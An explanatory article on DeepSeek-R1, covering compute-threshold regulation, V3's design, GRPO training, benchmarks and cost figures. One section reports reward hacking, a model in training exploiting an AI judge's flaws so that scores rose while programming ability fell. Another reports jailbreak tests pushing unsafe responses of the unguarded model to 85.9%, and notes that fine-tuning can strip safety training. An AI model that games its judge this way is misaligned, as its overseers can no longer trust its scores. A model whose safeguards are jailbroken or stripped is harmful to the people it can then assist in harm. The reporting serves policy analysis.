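# DeepSeek-R1 and the assumption that only a few companies can build frontier AI

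## The belief before 2025 that a few companies would build frontier AI

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek put the model's parameters online for anyone to download and reported a low training cost.

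The release of DeepSeek-R1 mattered to governments because of the few-developers assumption, the belief that so few organisations can build the most capable AI models that regulating them covers the main risks. This belief lay behind most proposals from 2023 on to regulate the most advanced AI, which placed duties on developers, the organisations that train the models, and tried to keep the burden off users. This approach makes sense if a regulator has only a few developers to watch.

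### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in roughly this sense, under which a model at the frontier one year drops out the next. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, instead defines a frontier model by its danger, as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The two definitions cover the same models as long as only the newest ones are dangerous, but not once a dangerous capability is old and cheap enough that other models have it too.

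A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, modify it and share copies. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, though the training data and code may stay private.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Regulators took an interest in training compute because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute and data grow. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs oversight. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against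 Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that these thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability to pre-select potentially dangerous models, but concedes that the method is imprecise.

### Five claims in one

The few-developers assumption breaks into five claims, which people tended to assert together.

1. Number: few organisations can build frontier models.
2. Cost: they are few because a frontier training run costs more than anyone else can pay.
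3. Visibility: a run of that size needs so much hardware and electricity that a government can know about it in advance.
4. Legal reach: the organisations that can do it fall under the regulator's authority.
5. Durability: the other four hold for long enough that a law can be passed, take effect and make a difference.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a training run could be very large, very expensive and visible in satellite images, but take place in a country where the regulator has no power.

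### The case for the assumption

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave perhaps the fullest statement of this belief in September 2024, four months before R1. He wrote that frontier development depends on huge, visible infrastructure, so international governance can concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. He expected training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, and then tens of billions. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, another ten-thousandfold increase, was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. In his view, no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much money.

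A well-documented rise in training costs supported this forecast. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months for over a decade. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, compute therefore grows sixteenfold while its unit price at best halves, so the total cost rises roughly eightfold. Only organisations with fast-growing budgets can keep up.

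Much of the cost claim was a projection. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, which many large companies and most governments could afford. At that price, shortages of chips and skill also kept the field small. The argument that outsiders could never afford to enter depended on billion-dollar training runs that had not yet happened.

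The claim that frontier AI development is visible to outsiders had stronger support. Sastry and colleagues describe AI supercomputers as tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, housed in buildings the size of several football fields. These supercomputers cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and an allocation of power. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. But they note that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. They also note that an inspector who found the building still wouldn't know which model was training there unless the owner monitored the workloads and reported them, which would raise privacy problems.

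Legal reach had the least supporting argument of the five. Anderljung and colleagues wrote mainly with the United States in mind, and they counted criminals and adversary governments among the actors that regulation cannot reach. They worried that strict rules would drive companies to laxer countries. They suggested regulating the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based, reasoning that companies want to keep those customers.

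The more serious proposal for governing developers abroad was to control access to chips. Sastry and colleagues contrasted chips with data, algorithms and trained weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Rules restricting access to such information may burden law-abiding and domestic actors without deterring foreign ones. Chips are physical, so their owners can stop others from using them and governments can count them. A small number of firms also dominate key steps in their production. Belfield noted that each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He wanted governments to use that bottleneck to deny the newest chips to companies that refused oversight and, in time, to countries without a certified regime.

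The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. For Chinese developers, the "reach" in the fourth claim therefore meant the power to limit their supply of hardware. The restrictions did not require them to test models or report accidents, so a developer that could manage with the chips it had would have no obligations to the American regulator.

The proponents' own evidence was weakest on whether frontier AI would stay with a few companies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, has a table of how fast earlier capabilities spread. DeepMind had a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. A group of researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in about two years. Users leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA within a week. Others generally matched or beat a newly announced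 result within one to two years, according to the paper, and a licensing law can easily take that long to pass.

They acknowledged in their section on limitations that the regime relies partly on highly capable models needing large amounts of resources. If millions of actors could build frontier models, rather than "a handful", they thought the effort might have to shift towards regulating use and defending against harm. Belfield likewise listed the developments that would undercut his scenarios: an end to the scaling laws, trouble concentrating enough electricity, significant algorithmic improvements, or training spread across many sites.

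### What efficiency does to the number of developers

The best analysis of how the assumption might stop being true, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), came from within the same group of researchers. It begins with falling prices. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

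Such falls happen because hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations, and because algorithms improve, so a given performance takes fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues write the combination as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h turns dollars into operations, f_a turns operations into performance, and p is the resulting performance. Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance each year.

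A made-up example shows how the two fit together. A leading company spends $100 million on a training run, a mid-sized company $10 million, and a university group $1 million. Reaching some capability, X, costs $100 million in year 0, and the cost of any given performance falls tenfold every two years, the rate that Mosaic's claim would imply.

| Year | Cost of reaching X | Who can afford X | What the leader's $100 million buys, at year-0 prices |
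|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | the leader | $100 million of training |
| 2 | $10 million | the leader and the mid-sized company | $1 billion of training |
| 4 | $1 million | all three | $10 billion of training |

By year 4 the university group can build X, which only the leader could build at the start. The leader has meanwhile moved on to a model that would have cost $10 billion in year 0, and it still has ten times the resources of the mid-sized company. The leader is alone at the top of the field throughout, even as the number of developers who can build X grows from one to two to three.

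It can remain true that only a few companies are at the frontier, even as each particular capability spreads to many more. If the worst risks always come from the newest and strongest model, regulators need only watch the leader. But if the danger is a particular capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, it remains just as dangerous in the hands of other developers after the leader has moved on to something better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They see the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread as time to prepare. Governments could learn from the leading developers what is coming, tighten controls on things like synthetic DNA, and use the leaders' stronger models for defence. They note, however, that in biotechnology the attacker may have the advantage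 even against a better model.

The simple version of this argument assumes fixed budgets, but the leaders' budgets were growing fast. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders had also stopped publishing their methods, which slows everyone else down. Both trends widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. The gap would narrow if extra performance stopped being useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, because the leader would then gain little from further progress while the rest caught up.

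The simple version also limits each developer to models it has trained itself. This assumption fails if the leader in the example publishes its weights. The university group can then have X in year 0 with only a download and the hardware to run it, and the leader cannot later take it back. Pilz and colleagues had in mind Meta's Llama 2, whose weights the company released in July 2023. They discuss such releases as a large investor's choice, and a government with authority over the investor could in principle influence that choice.

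### Compute thresholds and the laws that used them

A law that applies to only a few developers has to define which ones. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, and someone may have stolen it by the time training finishes. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues described a simple substitute for testing, a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Such a threshold is objective, and developers can tell in advance whether a planned run will cross it. Those who cross it can also afford to comply, since a run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more in compute alone at the prices of the time. They listed this as one option and declined to recommend any.

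President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the same figure. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and had a separate threshold for very large data centres. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace both thresholds with better ones. Schuett and colleagues observed that the order's reporting duties applied only to systems more advanced than any in existence, so at first they covered no models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1.

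The European Union set the threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, adopted in May 2024, creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers have to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first to exceed. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so in principle the Act does not depend on it. Caputo doubts that this would work in practice with many developers, because the definitions are vague and the EU's AI Office has limited staff. He thinks the regulators were implicitly relying on a few leading companies that they could keep track of.

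California came closest to writing the cost claim into a statute. Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million. Such a law would then stop covering models trained at that scale, though they would be no less capable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might turn out just as dangerous.

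Two months earlier, Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher at Cohere For AI who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, had criticized thresholds more broadly. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons, which applies directly to reasoning models, is that a developer can make a finished model much more capable without adding to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. For instance, the model can work through a problem in steps or generate many answers and pick the best. A threshold on training compute doesn't count this extra computation.

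Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already defended thresholds more modestly in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as "one tool among many" to combine with tests of what a model can do. That answers part of Hooker's case, because a first filter can be crude if better tests follow it. It does not help with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Proponents of a compute threshold disagreed about whether it should rise or fall over time. A fixed threshold misses risky models as better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, and it covers more and more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from a few months after R1, gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold over time to keep up with efficiency.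 Belfield said the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it would continue to cover only a few systems. Lowering the threshold keeps models with a given dangerous capability under regulation, but leaves the regulator with a great many developers to supervise. Raising it keeps the list short, but after a few years the rule no longer covers models with the capabilities that prompted it.

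## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1, and how well R1 performed

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It got little public attention before R1, although it had spent 2024 developing and publishing most of what went into that model. Early in the year it introduced the algorithm that it later used to train R1 to reason. In May it published V2, which already had the two main features of R1's design. In November it released an online preview called R1-lite, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. V3 came out in December, and R1 followed on 20 January 2025.

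Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued soon after R1's release that most of the difficulty lay in having a strong, cheap and fast base model, meaning a model that has only gone through pre-training. DeepSeek already had one in V3. It had also mentioned R1 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which explained that DeepSeek had used outputs from a model in the "R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader of DeepSeek's papers could therefore have anticipated R1, but proponents of the few-developers assumption had expected to identify developers by the size of their buildings.

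### V3, the base model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 passes each token through 61 layers of calculation and then predicts the next one. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every prediction, but V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that leaves most of the parameters unused each time.

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of the network with 257 small ones, called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. V3 scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. It needs no more arithmetic per token than a much smaller model, though all 671 billion still have to fit in memory.

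This design works badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Different chips hold different experts, so the chips holding unpopular ones sit idle. Developers usually correct for this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underloaded ones. The bonus affects which experts V3 uses but not how much weight their outputs get.

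The other main feature, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model writes long texts. To produce each new token, a language model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It stores these numbers to avoid calculating them again. V3 has 128 attention heads with 128 dimensions each, so an ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, less than a fiftieth as many. Of these, 512 are a compressed version from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 carry information about the token's position. The saving matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which may write ten thousand tokens before it answers. In exchange, V3 does more arithmetic on long texts than most models.

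DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers developers commonly use. In theory this doubles the speed, and it reduces the memory needed. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large number can leave too little precision for the others that share its scale. To limit the loss of precision, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the error during training stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

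DeepSeek ran the training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 American export rules. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the H100's speed, which is a problem for a mixture of experts because tokens constantly have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. Epoch AI calculates that, on pessimistic assumptions, just one of the several transfers involved would have taken 11 days, and all of them together could have taken longer than the entire training run. DeepSeek wrote software to move data while the chips were calculating, and it limited each token to experts on at most four machines of eight chips each. Even so, Epoch estimates that the chips' useful output was about 23% of their theoretical maximum.

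A cluster of this size is also hard to spot from outside. 2,048 H100 chips draw about 2.6 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, at the rate Sastry and colleagues calculated. That is roughly a two-thousandth of the power in Belfield's scenario for 2030.

### V3 and the compute thresholds

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took a little under two months. A standard approximation for training compute is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

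6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order and California's vetoed bill. It was also about a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

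The mixture-of-experts design accounts for much of this. If all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, the same calculation would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. Other factors also reduced the compute V3 needed. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has no experts and about a tenth of V3's total parameters, took around twice as much compute to train as V3 and performs considerably worse. Epoch attributes the difference to progress in algorithms, and suspects that DeepSeek's data were better too. Pilz and colleagues expected capabilities to spread through this kind of algorithmic progress.

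### R1-Zero: learning to reason from right and wrong answers

V3 was a good general model, but it solved only 39% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. R1 solved 80%. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. DeepSeek's researchers began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model many worked examples by humans before they start reinforcement learning. The researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. Their only instruction to the base model was to write its reasoning between two tags and then give its answer.

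The scoring was equally simple. A response earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was correct and a format reward if its tags were in the right place, weighted equally. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and software could check the answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. The team left out mathematical proofs because software could not easily check them. They also avoided using a second AI model as the judge, because a model in training tends to learn to exploit the judge's flaws and get high scores for bad answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

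The algorithm that turns scores into changes to the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. Each answer i gets a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, A_i, by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the group has four answers, with one point for accuracy and one for format.

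| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes the reasoning that led to 408 more likely and the reasoning that led to the other three answers less likely. The format point makes no difference because all four answers earned it. If three answers had been right and one wrong, each right answer would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the question.

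GRPO adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) × Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL ]

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρ_i for good answers and lowering it for bad ones increases J. The clip function limits ρ_i to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round doesn't increase J any further. In R1's first reinforcement stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek kept β small, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps.

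The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, often as large as the one being trained, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is especially hard when the model being trained may later notice a mistake and change course. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when run with PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was that it used fewer computing resources and was easier to run.

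Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its responses also grew much longer, though no rule rewarded length. The model increasingly went back over its work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

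DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that emerged without human examples, but the base model had already been trained on plenty of human reasoning. Its pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this material let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

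GRPO needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, so a developer with a weak one can't simply copy the rest of DeepSeek's method. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 93% of the time. With a 1% chance, only 15% of groups will include a success, and the model can't learn from the rest how to get the answer right.

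### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, its output was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from V3's base model.

1. Cold start. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, and the team kept the responses that were correct and readable. V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, with human annotators supplying models of that style and checking the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples, meaning that it trained the model to imitate them.
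2. First reinforcement stage. This worked much as it had for R1-Zero, with an additional reward for the share of words in the right language. That reward made the reasoning easier to read, at a slight cost in performance.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. The model from the second stage wrote several responses to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 samples on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on the whole collection.
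4. Second reinforcement stage. This lasted 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning questions with general requests. For the general requests DeepSeek did use AI judges, trained to score helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the AI judges only in the last 400 steps of the fourth stage because of reward hacking. In one experiment, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that rewards from AI judges are only feasible once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

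Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Codeforces (programming contests, rated on a scale like chess ratings) measure reasoning. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's responses to a reference model's.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
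|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After a single training run with automatic scoring, R1-Zero already had most of R1's ability in mathematics and science. The four stages added little or nothing in those subjects, and R1 is worse than R1-Zero at graduate-level science. The four stages did make the model much better at programming contests and turned it into something people would want to use.

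That run was small compared with V3's training. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek had not yet published how many answers it sampled, so Epoch used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 questions and 16 answers to each, which is 128 times fewer answers per step. With these settings, Epoch's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for the whole run. Responses longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch assumed would raise this somewhat.

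Chip time is a better guide to the effort, because chips work inefficiently while generating text. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data together. That is about 5% of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, the basis for the much-quoted $5.6 million training cost. Even with Epoch's original estimate doubled to allow for the later stages, V3 and R1 together come to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

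R1 also supports Sara Hooker's objection that training compute doesn't include the computation a model does when it answers. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 62% of them. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 25%. GPT-4o could not close the gap by trying more often. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only from 9% to 13%. A model needs extra training to use the extra tokens well, but that training adds little to the total training compute counted toward a threshold.

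### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use the models commercially, modify them and share the modified versions. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI kept the full reasoning of o1 secret. Epoch AI suggests it did so because revealing a model's reasoning helps other developers copy its ability to reason, since DeepSeek's third stage shows that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

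DeepSeek demonstrated this itself by fine-tuning six smaller models on the 800,000 samples, without applying reinforcement learning to them. Four were Alibaba's Qwen models and two were Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek, the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions performed about as well as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. The software company Modular notes on its R1 page that the six models remain under the licences of the originals.

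The additional training needed very little compute. The 804,745 samples average about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives around 2 × 10^21 FLOP, in addition to the compute Alibaba had already used to train the original. Belfield gives the same figure for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

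The smaller models matter because few people can run R1 itself. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800 chips can hold. A company or university can rent enough hardware, but most individuals cannot. The smallest of the six models runs on an ordinary laptop.

Users who download R1 also get it without the safeguards of DeepSeek's own service. That service checks conversations for a list of suspicious terms and has V3 review the ones it flags. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system. It used questions designed to elicit harmful responses and more than 2,000 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The *Nature* supplement reports the share of responses that an AI judge considered unsafe.

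| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's safeguards | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The result for o1 includes whatever safeguards OpenAI runs around it, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where R1 does about as well or better. But a regulator can require safeguards only from those who run a service. Someone with the weights can run the model without them, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning can also undo the model's safety training.

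### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. The table lists every benchmark for which DeepSeek had scores for both models, and adds V3 to show what the reasoning training changed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics, mostly easier | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
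| Codeforces (rating) | programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
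| DROP | questions about a given text | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI counts o1 ahead of R1 on 6 of 11 benchmarks, but DeepSeek's table lists Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile. With Codeforces counted once, each model leads on 5 of 10. The margins favour o1, which leads by 8 points on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA, while R1's largest lead is 2.5 points.

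R1 had caught up on tasks where software can check the answer, which were the tasks its training rewarded. It improved much less on practical software engineering. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks because the tests take a long time to run. R1 also stayed well behind in factual knowledge, which comes mainly from pre-training and which reinforcement learning can do little to improve.

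Epoch expected o1 to be somewhat better than R1 overall, because a developer's own benchmarks tend to make its model look better than it is. A company chooses which results to publish and can leave out the bad ones. DeepSeek also had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's reported scores instead of testing o1 itself. The two companies may have tested under different conditions.

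The test questions may also have been in the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, so the training data may still contain reworded questions from benchmarks that date from before 2024.

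One check is to use questions that did not exist during training. On a 15-problem AIME paper from 2025, R1 scored 75%, o1 80% and V3 22%. The gap between R1 and o1 is less than one problem, and R1's mathematical ability was evidently real. Users also rated R1 highly. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses.

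R1 gave customers similar results to o1 for less than a twentieth of the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged about $2.2 for R1. VentureBeat gives the input prices as $15 and $0.55. Epoch thinks most of this gap comes from profit margins, with OpenAI charging far more than its costs and DeepSeek charging close to its own. The prices are therefore poor evidence of how efficient either model is, and no evidence of what it cost to train.

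### How far behind DeepSeek was

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. R1 came out 130 days later. The lag was shorter by other measures. DeepSeek's own preview roughly matched o1-preview in November, after about ten weeks, and the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared with R1 was only five weeks old when R1 appeared.

Release dates make DeepSeek look closer to the frontier than it was, because a company may have a much better model than the one it sells. R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model that OpenAI's customers could use, but OpenAI had already announced a better one, o1's successor o3, in December 2024. The Decoder, a news site on AI, wrote at R1's release that DeepSeek might close the gap with o3 in its next model if it kept up its pace. Epoch, comparing base models, put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in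 how efficiently its software used compute.

Even six months is well short of the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues had found typical in 2023.

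## What the models cost, and the dispute over DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek was a few months behind the leading American companies and seemed to have spent far less. The figure most people quoted, $5.6 million, was the cost of one training run for V3. It excluded the research behind both models and the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025. Many people who argued about DeepSeek's costs over the following weeks were counting different expenses.

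### DeepSeek's two figures

The V3 figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It counts GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

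DeepSeek calculated the dollar amounts by multiplying the hours by $2, the hourly rent it assumed for an H800. It never paid these amounts in rent because it did not rent the servers, as the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out. DeepSeek also wrote that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes.

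The R1 figure appeared eight months after the model, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Stage of R1's training | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
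| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some secondary accounts give 648 chips. The supplement has "64*8", which is 512, so the larger number probably comes from a copy that lost the multiplication sign. The reported totals also fit only 512, because with 648 chips the two training runs alone would have taken about 180,000 GPU-hours.

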